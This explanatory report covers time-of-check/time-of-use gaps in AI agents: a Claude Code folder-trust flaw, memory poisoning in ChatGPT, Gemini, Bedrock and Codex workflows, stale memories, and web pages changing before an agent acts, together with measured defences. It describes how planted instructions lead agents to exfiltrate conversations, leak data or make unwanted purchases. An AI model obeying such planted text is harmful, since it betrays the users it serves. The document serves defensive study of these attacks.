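With Downloads, the user had at least given the saved yes to the folder where the agent was working. CVE-2026-40068, a flaw in Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, let a malicious project use a yes that the user had given to a different folder.

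The flaw involved worktrees, which are separate copies of a project that each contain a record pointing to the main project. Claude Code used this record when deciding whether to trust a folder, presumably so that people would not have to approve every worktree of a project they had already trusted. According to Rapid7, it did not validate the record's contents. A malicious project could therefore point to a path that the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the project's hooks. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

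The victim had to copy the project and start Claude Code in it, and the attacker had to know or guess a trusted path. That is harder with a stranger than with a colleague whose computer has a familiar setup.

The flaw was that Claude Code matched the yes to a path and let the project specify which path that was. This was not strictly a TOCTOU flaw, since neither the trusted folder nor the malicious one changed. Making the yes expire sooner would have reduced the number of paths an attacker could use, but any recently trusted path would still have worked. If Claude Code had instead recorded which hooks the user had approved, the malicious project's hooks would not have matched.

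### Which products ask again

Several products now ask a second time, but mostly about one kind of change.

| Product | What leads to a new prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | A new or changed MCP server entry | Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Mindgard |
| Cursor (the editor) | Any change to an MCP server entry | Check Point's test of version 1.3 |
| Deep Agents Code | A changed server definition, or a different copy of the project | LangChain's documentation |
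| Codex | A new or changed hook | Datadog Security Labs |
| Claude Code | A project server awaiting approval; any launch in the home directory | Anthropic's documentation |
| Gemini CLI | None described; one question per folder | Google's documentation |
| Bob | None described; one question per folder | IBM's documentation |

In February 2026, Mindgard found that Claude Code showed no new prompt after a change to a server the user had already approved. Anthropic closed the report without promising to change this. Codex has a similar gap. It prompts the user about changed hooks, but in Datadog's tests a project's MCP server started without a separate prompt.

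Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from LangChain, has the most careful design in the table. When a user chooses to always allow a server, the agent stores a fingerprint of the server's definition with the approval. It reads these approvals only from the user's own settings, so a project cannot approve its own servers the way one does in TrustFall.

Deep Agents Code also handles worktrees more strictly than the flawed versions of Claude Code did. If a server has a fixed remote address, an approval in one worktree counts in the project's other worktrees. If the server runs a command on the user's machine, the approval holds only in the worktree where the user gave it, so the user has to approve the server again in each other worktree where they want to use it.

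## Memory written in one session and trusted in the next

With persistent memory, the agent itself writes the material it later relies on, whereas a trusted folder usually changes because a person, a package or a browser adds files to it.

### How notes get into memory and come back

Products differ in what triggers a save. GitHub gives its Copilot agents a memory tool, which the model calls when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks, according to GitHub (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini have memory tools too. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can instead save a summary of every session. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the process in October 2025:

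1. When a session ends, Bedrock sends the conversation to a language model and asks for a summary of what the user wanted and what the agent did. The conversation includes whatever the agent's tools returned, such as the text of web pages.
2. Bedrock stores the summary, usually separately for each user, for up to 365 days.
3. When the user starts a new session, Bedrock adds the stored summaries to the system instructions, the text that tells the model how to behave.

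When an agent visits a web page, the page's text reaches the summary as tool output, and any part the summary keeps is later included in the agent's system instructions. Models give those instructions a lot of weight, so saving text from the page gives it more authority.

Other systems load only some of their notes. In January 2026, Copilot loaded the most recent ones for the project. Many research systems search for the notes most similar to the user's new request.

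Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the general cycle as two formulas. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and τₜ the record of everything that happened in it. Then

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)  and  Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ is the retrieval step, which selects the notes cₜ the model sees. U is the update after the session, which may extract, rewrite, merge or link notes. The record τₜ includes tool results, so a stranger who controls a web page or sends an email can influence what U saves. Retrieval selects notes by their relevance to the request, and a false note can be as relevant as a true one.

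### False notes and outdated notes

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. An agent that follows the email may leak one invoice, but if it has memory, it may save the preference and leak every later invoice too.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe a different problem, in which a saved memory becomes outdated. A user asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the payment account matching the number, pays it, and saves the account in memory. The number later passes to a different contact. The next time the user asks for a payment to that number, the agent skips the lookup and pays the saved account, so the money goes to the wrong person.

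Only the payment case is strictly a TOCTOU gap, because the saved account was correct when it was checked and became wrong later. The invoice note was false from the start, like the fake extension in Cursor's marketplace, so it could do harm without anything changing. The check was weak or missing, and saving the note to memory delayed the harm.

The two problems also need different remedies. Looking up the phone number again before paying would prevent the wrong payment. The agent can't look up the invoice preference anywhere, so it would have to ask the user.

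### Planted notes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock

Soon after OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, security researcher Johann Rehberger found that untrusted content could make it save false notes. He reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he demonstrated a planted note that made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI fixed this in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. Rehberger recounts these events in his Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

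The fix stopped data from leaving by that route. According to Rehberger, websites and documents could still cause notes to be saved to memory. OpenAI had limited what a planted note could do but had not improved the check on what went into memory.

Rehberger had reported the route to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI partly closed it in the web version that December, but released the macOS and Android apps without the protection. An attack of this kind ended with the conversation until ChatGPT gained memory, which meant that one visit to a malicious page could expose every later conversation.

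Google tried to protect Gemini's memory at the time of saving. Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processes untrusted data. In December 2024 Rehberger told Google that a document could still make Gemini save false notes. Google rated both the likelihood and impact as low, and Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in 2025, mentions no fix.

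Gemini shows a notice when it saves a note, with a link to the list of saved notes, so an attentive user could find and delete a false one. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask the user to confirm each note before saving it. The user would then have to make a decision, whereas a notice is easy to ignore.

Unit 42 tested Bedrock with a simple travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. In the test, a user gave the assistant the address of a malicious page. The assistant showed no sign of anything wrong, but its end-of-session summary included the page's hidden instructions. When the user came back several days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

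Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional protections off, and Amazon replied that turning on the one for prompt attacks would have been effective. Unit 42 agreed that the protections can stop this particular attack and said Bedrock itself was not at fault. The demonstration shows that the default summary process can carry instructions from a web page into later sessions. Unit 42 did not report a success rate, with or without the protections.

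### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also tried to plant notes in assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

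The user in these cases approved a single task, summarizing an article, but the note could influence recommendations for months. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare suppliers.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved notes, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. Looking through the notes would catch some planted ones, but a note that calls a website reliable looks much like one the user might have asked for. Clearing the memory also deletes the useful notes.

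### When other people can write the notes

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so an attacker can affect another user without tricking them into opening anything. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attacker who is an ordinary user of the agent. The attacker sends requests designed to make the agent save misleading records of its own work. When another user later makes a similar request, the agent retrieves those records as examples to follow.

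The researchers tested an agent for medical records, one for online shopping and one for general questions. With the medical agent, one goal of the attack was to make a request about one patient return another patient's data. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests then produced the result the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57% for one set of hospital records to 99% for one version of the shopping agent.

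The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user considered successful, but that user could be the attacker. Keeping a separate memory for each user would stop the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. It would also prevent the agent from learning from other people's tasks.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented a related weakness in a workflow that ran Codex in two passes over the same files. In the first pass, an attacker could use a GitHub issue, which outsiders can submit, to get instructions written into the project's AGENTS.md file. The second pass had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted, according to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Underhill (2026) writes in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted issue could be enough to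 compromise an automated workflow.

This instruction file came from an earlier run of the agent, not from a browser download. It served as memory between the passes, and the second pass treated a stranger's words as the project's own instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the research came out.

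Isolation works well in an automated build, where each job can start from a clean copy of the project. A personal assistant can't use the same fix, because its memory exists to carry information from one session to the next.

### How often a planted note leads to harm

A planted note does harm only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Yang and colleagues measured these steps separately in 155 runs, each a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking or team chat. In the first task, they added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows results for the 93 runs that stayed within one kind of work. These runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems.

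| Memory system | Runs in which the instruction reached memory | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent carried it out | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems saved the instruction, or part of it, almost every time. Mem0 did so less often, possibly because it extracts individual facts from a session and leaves out the rest. Graphiti saved the instruction but usually didn't retrieve it, because its search returns short facts instead of full records. The agent carried out retrieved instructions only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0.

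When the researchers had another model refine the wording of these simple instructions for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9% and 46%.

A fuller memory made the attack weaker. Yang and colleagues also ran mixed tasks with a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Because each run included many tasks, the agent still carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of runs with Memora. Dong and colleagues saw a clear drop in only one of three settings, where success fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100. In both studies the agent retrieved notes by search, so other notes could be retrieved instead of the planted one. A system that loads every note would not get this protection.

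Planted notes also spread, because an agent that acts on one may save a new note that describes what it did and repeats the instruction. In the 93 runs, between 18% and 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction got it at least partly from such a copy. A user who deleted the original note could therefore still have the instruction in the agent's memory.

Filtering notes before the agent saves them has so far been a poor defence. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 on one set of hospital records but none of 135 in the shopping test. A general prompt caught 123 on the same records, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests, which would make the agent nearly useless. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing filters get much worse when the attack is less direct, for example when a note becomes harmful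 only in a later situation, because a filter can't recognise that kind of note from its text alone.

Saving and retrieving less would reduce the risk, but it would also make the memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving generously helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### When a correct note goes out of date

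Ren and Zhang measured how outdated notes affect an agent in a simulated set of apps for payments, messages, music and other everyday tasks. The agent did each task six times. After the third time, the researchers changed the data so that the correct answer or recipient was different, but gave the agent no sign of the change. They also ran the tasks in a copy of the apps where nothing changed.

On 700 of these tasks, an agent that reused its notes succeeded 83.4% of the time in the last three rounds when nothing had changed, and 18.4% of the time when something had. To separate the effect of the change from everything else, Ren and Zhang compared the first three rounds with the last three in both versions:

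(0.184 − 0.784) − (0.834 − 0.786) = −0.648

The first bracket is the drop in the changed apps, and the second is the improvement from practice in the unchanged ones. The change therefore lowered the agent's success rate by about 65 percentage points. An agent with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change, far more often than the agent with outdated notes.

Some of the mistakes, such as paying the wrong person, would be hard to undo. In tasks that consisted only of actions, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, while the agent without memory did so once.

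The researchers changed a relevant fact in every task, so the figures don't show how often this happens in normal use. Most of what an assistant saves about a person probably stays true for months. But the agent behaves the same way whether or not a note is still true, and a user who has seen it get the same task right three times has little reason to check its work the fourth time.

### Old and new versions of the same fact

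An agent may learn about a change and still use the old fact. If it saves the new version without deleting the old one, both match a question on that subject about equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Overwriting the old note would solve this, but the system first has to recognise that the two notes describe the same fact.

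Labelling each note with its source and date helps a model choose current information over outdated information. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small models an outdated note together with the current information. Without labels, the models chose correctly 37% to 49% of the time. Labels raised this to between 72% and 95%, and removing the outdated note raised it to between 95% and 100%.

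Date and source labels can also mislead models. Giving the outdated note a newer date than the current information raised the two larger models' reliance on it by 52 and 56 percentage points. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points across the four models. A memory system should therefore record the date and source itself instead of copying them from the text it saves, since an attacker can write any date into a web page. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents, and larger models may handle dates differently.

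*STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios, found that models could identify an outdated memory and still fail to use the new information. The best model scored 55.2%, according to Hu and Ramachandran.

After a fact in memory is corrected, conclusions that the agent drew from the old version can remain. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in place, and 99.6% when the researchers also removed the conclusion. To remove such conclusions automatically, a system has to record which notes it derived each one from.

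### Expiry dates

Deleting notes after a fixed time is simple and needs no judgement by the model. GitHub deletes any Copilot memory that goes unused for 28 days. Choosing the period is difficult, because a phone number may stay the same for ten years or change tomorrow. A short period discards many notes that are still true, and a long one leaves outdated notes in use.

Ren and Zhang compared expiry timers with a system that checks its notes against the live data. In tests where the data changed at random times, the checking system succeeded 89.1% of the time, 19 percentage points more than the timers, and cost 40% to 48% less.

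Expiry also gives little protection against planted notes because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant one just before the victim uses the agent.

### Checking a note before using it

Ren and Zhang's system saves the reasons for a note along with the note. For the payment, it would save the answer and also the fact that the phone number belonged to a particular contact with a particular account. More formally, each note has a list of lookups f₁ to fᵣ and the results v₁ to vᵣ that they gave when the agent saved it. Before using the note in the current state of the world W, the system repeats the lookups and accepts the note only if

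fⱼ(W) = vⱼ for every j.

If any result differs, the agent restarts the task. The lookups add little overhead because they only read data and don't involve the language model. In Jiang and colleagues' notation, the system checks shortly before the time of use that Bind still returns the same target.

After the silent change, this system rejected all 537 notes that had become invalid. None of the 4,615 notes it accepted in the main tests was outdated. It succeeded 70.6% of the time, slightly more often than the agent without memory, and each success cost about a quarter less. It acted on a wrong target once. When nothing had changed, it succeeded 80.7% of the time, against 83.4% for the agent that trusted its notes. Ren and Zhang attribute this gap to different prompts and to the system discarding valid notes when a task ran out of time, so the checks may have reduced accuracy very little.

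Checking is not always worthwhile. If p is the probability that a note is still valid, Ren and Zhang show that checking is cheaper than redoing the task when

C_verify < p (C_solve − C_reuse)

where the three costs are those of checking the note, doing the task from scratch and using a valid note. A phone number takes one lookup. A total over thousands of transactions may depend on all of them, and checking it can cost as much as calculating it again.

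The system can use a shorter check in some cases, but it may miss a change. To confirm which song in a collection has the most plays, it rechecks the few songs that were at the top and checks that no songs have been added or removed. It would miss a song that had since jumped from far down the list to first place.

The researchers also wrote the lookups for the 700 tasks by hand. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, a version in which the model wrote its own lookups succeeded 55.9% of the time after a change, compared with 55.2% for an agent without memory. The main benefit of memory on these tasks was a 23% lower cost.

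### Copilot's checks against the code

GitHub's Copilot, which is already available, uses a similar approach. When a Copilot agent saves a fact about a project, such as a rule that two files must list the same version number, it cites the lines of code that support the fact. A later agent has to read those lines in the current version of the project before relying on the fact. If the code contradicts it, Copilot's instructions encourage the agent to save a corrected version.

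GitHub tested this by planting false notes that contradicted the code and referred to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but gives no figures. The planted notes were also fairly easy to catch. A more careful attacker could cite real code that seems to support a bad conclusion, and an agent that checked only the cited lines might accept it.

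The checks added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. In a trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This suggests that the memory system is useful even with the checks, though the trial did not compare it with one that had no checks.

GitHub also lets Copilot save notes about a project only when it is working for someone with write access, and the project's owners can review and delete those notes. This keeps strangers from using the agent to save notes directly, although it may still read text they wrote.

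A personal preference may come with a quotation from the user, but Copilot has no code to compare it with, so it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. The 28-day limit may not remove an outdated preference, because the timer can restart each time Copilot judges the preference valid and uses it. The user can delete the preference, but first has to notice that Copilot is still following it.

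## Changes between an agent's check and its next action

A note in memory may take weeks to go out of date, but things an agent reads during a task, such as a price, an inbox or the position of a button, can change within seconds. Here the check is the agent's own reading and the use is its next action, usually without a person's approval.

### Why the gap lasts for seconds

An agent that operates a browser or desktop repeatedly captures the screen or page, sends it to the model, waits for the model to choose a step, and carries out that step on the live screen or page. Most of the gap between the capture and the action is the model's reasoning time.

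In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The interval from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang and colleagues found an interval of roughly 10 to 15 seconds in their tests of a browser agent. Both are much longer than the 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between tool calls. This is perhaps because a model needs longer to interpret a screenshot than a short text reply, though the studies also used different models.

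An agent deciding on a purchase doesn't see a price change until its next screen capture. A person might take just as long to decide, but would be looking at the screen when the price changed.

### Gaps between two tool calls

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong published TOCTOU-Bench, a set of tasks for studying gaps between tool calls. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test in which agents use simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts. They removed tasks designed to test planted instructions and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66.

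They then went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was still the same. Fifty-six tasks qualified. In one, the agent has to find the chat channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and reply that it is in the meeting room. Alice might find the mug after the agent reads her message but before it replies. The label means that a change at the wrong moment could cause a mistake, so the count shows how common the pattern is in everyday work, not how often agents make such mistakes.

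Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and labels each pair of tools that could form a check and a use. If the agent is about to complete such a pair, the monitor stops the call and alerts the user.
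- **Tool fusing.** The system replaces a labelled pair with a single tool that performs both operations, so the model does no reasoning between them.

The results measure different things.

| Defence | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | From 55 to 53 | Tasks, out of 66, for which the researchers judged the agent's plan vulnerable |
| State monitoring | 25% and 14% | Vulnerable sequences that the monitor detected, first among the reference sequences and then among the agent's own |
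| Tool fusing | From 1.70 to 0.07 seconds | Average time between the two calls, in the chat environment only |
| All three together | From 12% to 8% | Executed trajectories (the tool calls the agent actually made) that contained a vulnerability |

The first and last rows are not comparable. The researchers judged 55 of 66 plans vulnerable, or 83%, so the 12% in the last row must come from a different way of counting. The paper does not explain the difference, but the numbers suggest an answer. The monitor detected 14% of vulnerable sequences, and 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66. The monitor also seems to have raised almost no false alarms. Its reported AUC, an accuracy score on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.57. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

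AUC = (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

and a detection rate of 0.14 gives 0.57 when the false-alarm rate is zero. The last row therefore probably counts the trajectories that the monitor flagged, which fell from eight to five. If so, it leaves out most of the tasks that the researchers themselves considered vulnerable.

Lilienthal and Hong think prompt rewriting did little because the requests were already very specific. Rewording also can't give the agent a tool it lacks. If it has one tool for reading messages and another for posting them, it has to call one after the other, however the user phrases the request.

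Tool fusing had the largest effect, but it protects less than the shorter time suggests. In the coffee mug task, the agent had already read the messages and written its reply when the system substituted a fused tool, which fetched the list of channels again and posted the reply. Those two operations ran close together, but the reply still depended on the earlier reading. To close that gap, the fused tool would also have to compare the new reading with the earlier one and stop if they differed, and the paper describes no such comparison.

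### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents in March 2026 on DynWeb, a benchmark of 14 cases in which a web page changes after the agent has looked at it. Nine cases use purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule, and five use live websites. The changes are of three kinds:

- **Layout (five cases).** Something moves or appears. A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article, for example, or the promotions on Amazon's home page rotate.
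- **Values (seven cases).** A price, a bid or the number of items in stock changes, while the controls stay where they were.
- **Expiry (two cases).** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) expires before the agent submits it.

All ten agents failed every value and expiry case. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five layout cases, and the other seven agents failed all five.

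Those three agents tell the browser which page element to act on, such as a link to click, and the browser finds it wherever it is on the page. If the element is gone, the action usually fails without clicking anything else. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they click whatever is there at the time. One of them, Midscene, can read the page's structure but still clicks by position, and it failed all the layout cases.

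Like a Unix file descriptor, a reference to a page element does not protect against changed contents. If a price rises after an agent checks it, the "buy" button is still the same element in the same place, so the agent can click the correct button and still buy at the higher price.

Some of the failures matter much less than others. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, an agent failed if the price it reported had changed since it looked, but few users would mind a price that was only seconds old. The expiry cases mainly show that the agents were slow. The purchases and bids are better evidence of possible harm, because in those cases the agent spent money against the user's instructions.

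### The ticket that went from $500 to $700

In one DynWeb case, a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less.

1. The agent captures the page, which shows a price of $500.
2. While the model is reasoning, the price rises to $700. The purchase button does not move.
3. The model has seen only the first price, so it decides to buy.
4. The agent clicks the button. The next page does not show the new price, so the agent gets no second chance to notice it.

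In the notation of the first section, Bind returns $500 at the check and $700 at the use.

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, uses built-in browser features that report changes to a page. From the moment the agent captures the page, a monitor records added, deleted and resized elements, edited text, and changed links and labels. It ignores most cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. Immediately before the agent acts, the system checks this record. If it contains any changes, the system cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise the action goes ahead. In the ticket case, the record would contain the edited price, so the agent would not buy.

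The researchers added this validation check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as triggered if the agent went wrong at least once. Without a defence, all 14 were triggered. A warning in the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from an old capture and applied it to the new page. With the validation check, none was triggered, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

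The fall from 100% to 0% measures the mistakes that validation prevented, not the tasks that the agent completed, so an agent that never clicked anything would also have scored 0%. Stopping is the right result for the $700 ticket, but when a password has expired, stopping only saves the user from a rejected login.

### The remaining 0.13 seconds

Validation and the click are separate commands, and the page can still change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. Taking 10 seconds as a typical reasoning time, they calculate that the gap has shrunk by a factor of

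10 / 0.13 ≈ 77.

The remaining gap is also harder to exploit. Without validation, a malicious page could change at almost any time while the model was reasoning, but validation finds any such change in the record and stops the action. The change now has to come after the check, and the page can't detect when the check ends.

The researchers estimate the chance of success with a simple model. Suppose the reasoning time is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, which is less than b − a. A page that changes once, at the best possible time, then succeeds with probability

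w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) = 0.026

or about one time in 38. In practice, the attack worked even less often. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in which the page changed at a fixed time and 1,000 in which it changed at a random time within the range. The agent went wrong twice in the first set and three times in the second. They note that real reasoning times have no firm limits and that the remaining gap varies in length, so the formula is only a guide. The risk to any one purchase is small, though a malicious site with many agents among its visitors might still catch a few.

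### Changes that the page does not show

A monitor on the page can detect only changes to that page. It would miss a change if a booking site updated its database while the agent was on a later screen that doesn't show the changed fact.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this problem in a simulated workplace. In one task, the location of a clinic session changed after the agent had looked up the session and begun to book it. The agent could have found the new location by returning to the original page. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly when the confirmation step gave no extra information. It completed two correctly when that step included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the original page, and it followed the link only once. The model completed 15 correctly when the step showed the current location.

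In another task, the agent approved insurance claims after the policy's reimbursement limit had changed. The correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

so an agent that remembered the old limit could approve the wrong sum. The table shows how many of ten claims each model handled correctly.

| Model | No extra information | Current policy shown at approval |
|---|---|---|
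| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 | 5 |

The samples are small. Gemini's improvement was not statistically significant, and Sonnet's was not significant after the researchers corrected for the study's twelve tests. The clinic result for showing the location instead of only a reminder remained significant after the same correction.

Opus 5 went back to the policy page on its own in all ten claims where it was given no extra information, but its clinic results suggest that it rarely rechecked the session. One possible reason is that the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar hint. Telling an agent when a fact has to be true may work better than a general warning, at least with a strong model, but this is only a guess because the tasks also differed in other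 ways. There is better evidence for showing the agent the current value when it decides, which the application's developer can do without relying on the model to recheck.

Desktop agents have a similar gap. Xu built a check that runs just before each action and compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. In tests, it stopped all 180 attempts to interfere with the desktop, raised no false alarms and took less than 0.1 seconds. But it caught almost none of the web page changes that left the page looking the same. A page monitor like Jiang and colleagues' could catch some of these, so an agent that uses both a desktop and a browser probably needs both checks.

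### Stopping when nothing is wrong

Web pages also change for harmless reasons, such as when they load a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues' scheme stops the agent after any recorded change. They acknowledge that this will cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, but they did not measure how often. They suggest that web designers keep controls stable and separate them from advertising, which would also help human visitors, but an agent's developer can't count on designers to do this.

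Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, reproduced Xu's check and ran it on 49 tasks with changing pages, such as live dashboards and games. The check lowered the success rate from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. Su and colleagues argue that the rate fell because comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because their own version of the unprotected agent also scored 33.3% with the first model in a separate set of runs.

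NightWatch uses a small second model to watch the screen while the main model reasons. The second model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent is about to click is still there. Depending on the answers, ordinary code interrupts the reasoning or discards the planned action, and the agent starts the step again from the current screen. In a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square, and by then an orange one had moved into its place. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent's next one was correct.

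With the first model, NightWatch raised success on the changing pages to 44.2%. When the researchers turned off the part that discards actions, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, the share of steps with a stale action (one that was valid when the agent looked but not when it acted) fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. NightWatch discarded only about three actions per hundred tasks, so most of the improvement probably came from better timing of the agent's screenshots.

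NightWatch can't help when a screen changes faster than the main model can reason, because every new decision is out of date before the agent can act on it.

### Actions with a condition attached

Jiang and colleagues also propose two features that current browsers lack. The first would let a browser briefly freeze the part of a page that the agent is about to use. The second would let the agent send an action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. Otherwise, the browser would report the failure so that the agent could look again. Because the browser would check and act in a single step, this would eliminate the remaining 0.13-second gap.

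The condition would determine how many needless stops remained. Jiang and colleagues suggest conditions such as the target's identity, its position, or a hash of its relevant attributes. If the ticket price rose from $500 to $520, a hash that included the price would no longer match, and the agent would stop even though the user still wanted the ticket. A condition that the price is at most $600 would let the purchase through. But the browser could check this only against the price on the page. If the seller had raised the price without updating the page, the seller's server would have to check the condition.

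Databases can already do this, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how well it works for agents. The study used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database and inserted changes between the agent's read and its write. In one operation, an agent is about to promote a dataset that has passed validation. Somebody adds an audit note to the dataset's record, which changes the record's version number but has no bearing on the promotion. A failed validation also changes the version number, but should stop the promotion.

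The study compared three checks, each on 1,600 harmless changes. The strictest stopped the agent if anything in the database had changed, and it blocked every action. A check of the record's version number blocked 80% of actions, and a check of the stated condition blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write in the cases that the condition was meant to cover.

The condition check missed all five hazards that the conditions did not mention, such as a new job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. The other two checks caught three of them, so a cruder check gives some protection against dangers nobody thought to write down. For example, someone buying a ticket might state a maximum price but forget to mention the departure time.

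The version check was also safer when the software, rather than the model, supplied the expected version number. It allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number, because the model sometimes wrote the wrong one, and in none when the software recorded it as the agent read the data. The same presumably applies to browser actions, where the agent's software could keep the hash instead of asking the model to repeat it. Zheng and colleagues tested fairly small open models, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably.

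Google's Chrome browser has a more limited check for its own agent. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, validates an action just before the agent takes it and drops the action if validation fails. For comparison, the browser keeps the page content that the agent last observed. For a click at screen coordinates, the code checks that the click would land in the same frame (the main page or another page embedded in it) as when the agent looked. This could stop a click from landing in an embedded advertisement that has just appeared. But the check does not compare prices or other values, so it would not stop the purchase of the $700 ticket.

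Chrome's agent has also had trouble with outdated page data when nobody was attacking it. According to Chrome Story (2026), it sometimes failed to fill in forms because the browser's record of the form was out of date, and fields could be invisible by the time the agent tried to use them. Google changed the agent to click the first field before filling it in, which makes Chrome read the form again.

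## Re-verification: what to check again, and when

The fixes described so far draw on four remedies. For the programmer who trusted a folder on Monday and got a new start-up script on Wednesday, they would work like this:

- The agent attaches her decision to exact contents. It stores a hash of each start-up script with her yes, and the yes does not cover a script with a different hash.
- The agent checks again at the time of use. It examines the script on Wednesday, just before running it, instead of relying on Monday's answer.
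- The agent joins the check and the use in one step. It reads the script once, checks that copy and runs the same copy, so nobody can swap the file in between.
- The agent lets her trust expire. Her yes lapses after a week, say, and the agent asks again whether or not anything has changed.

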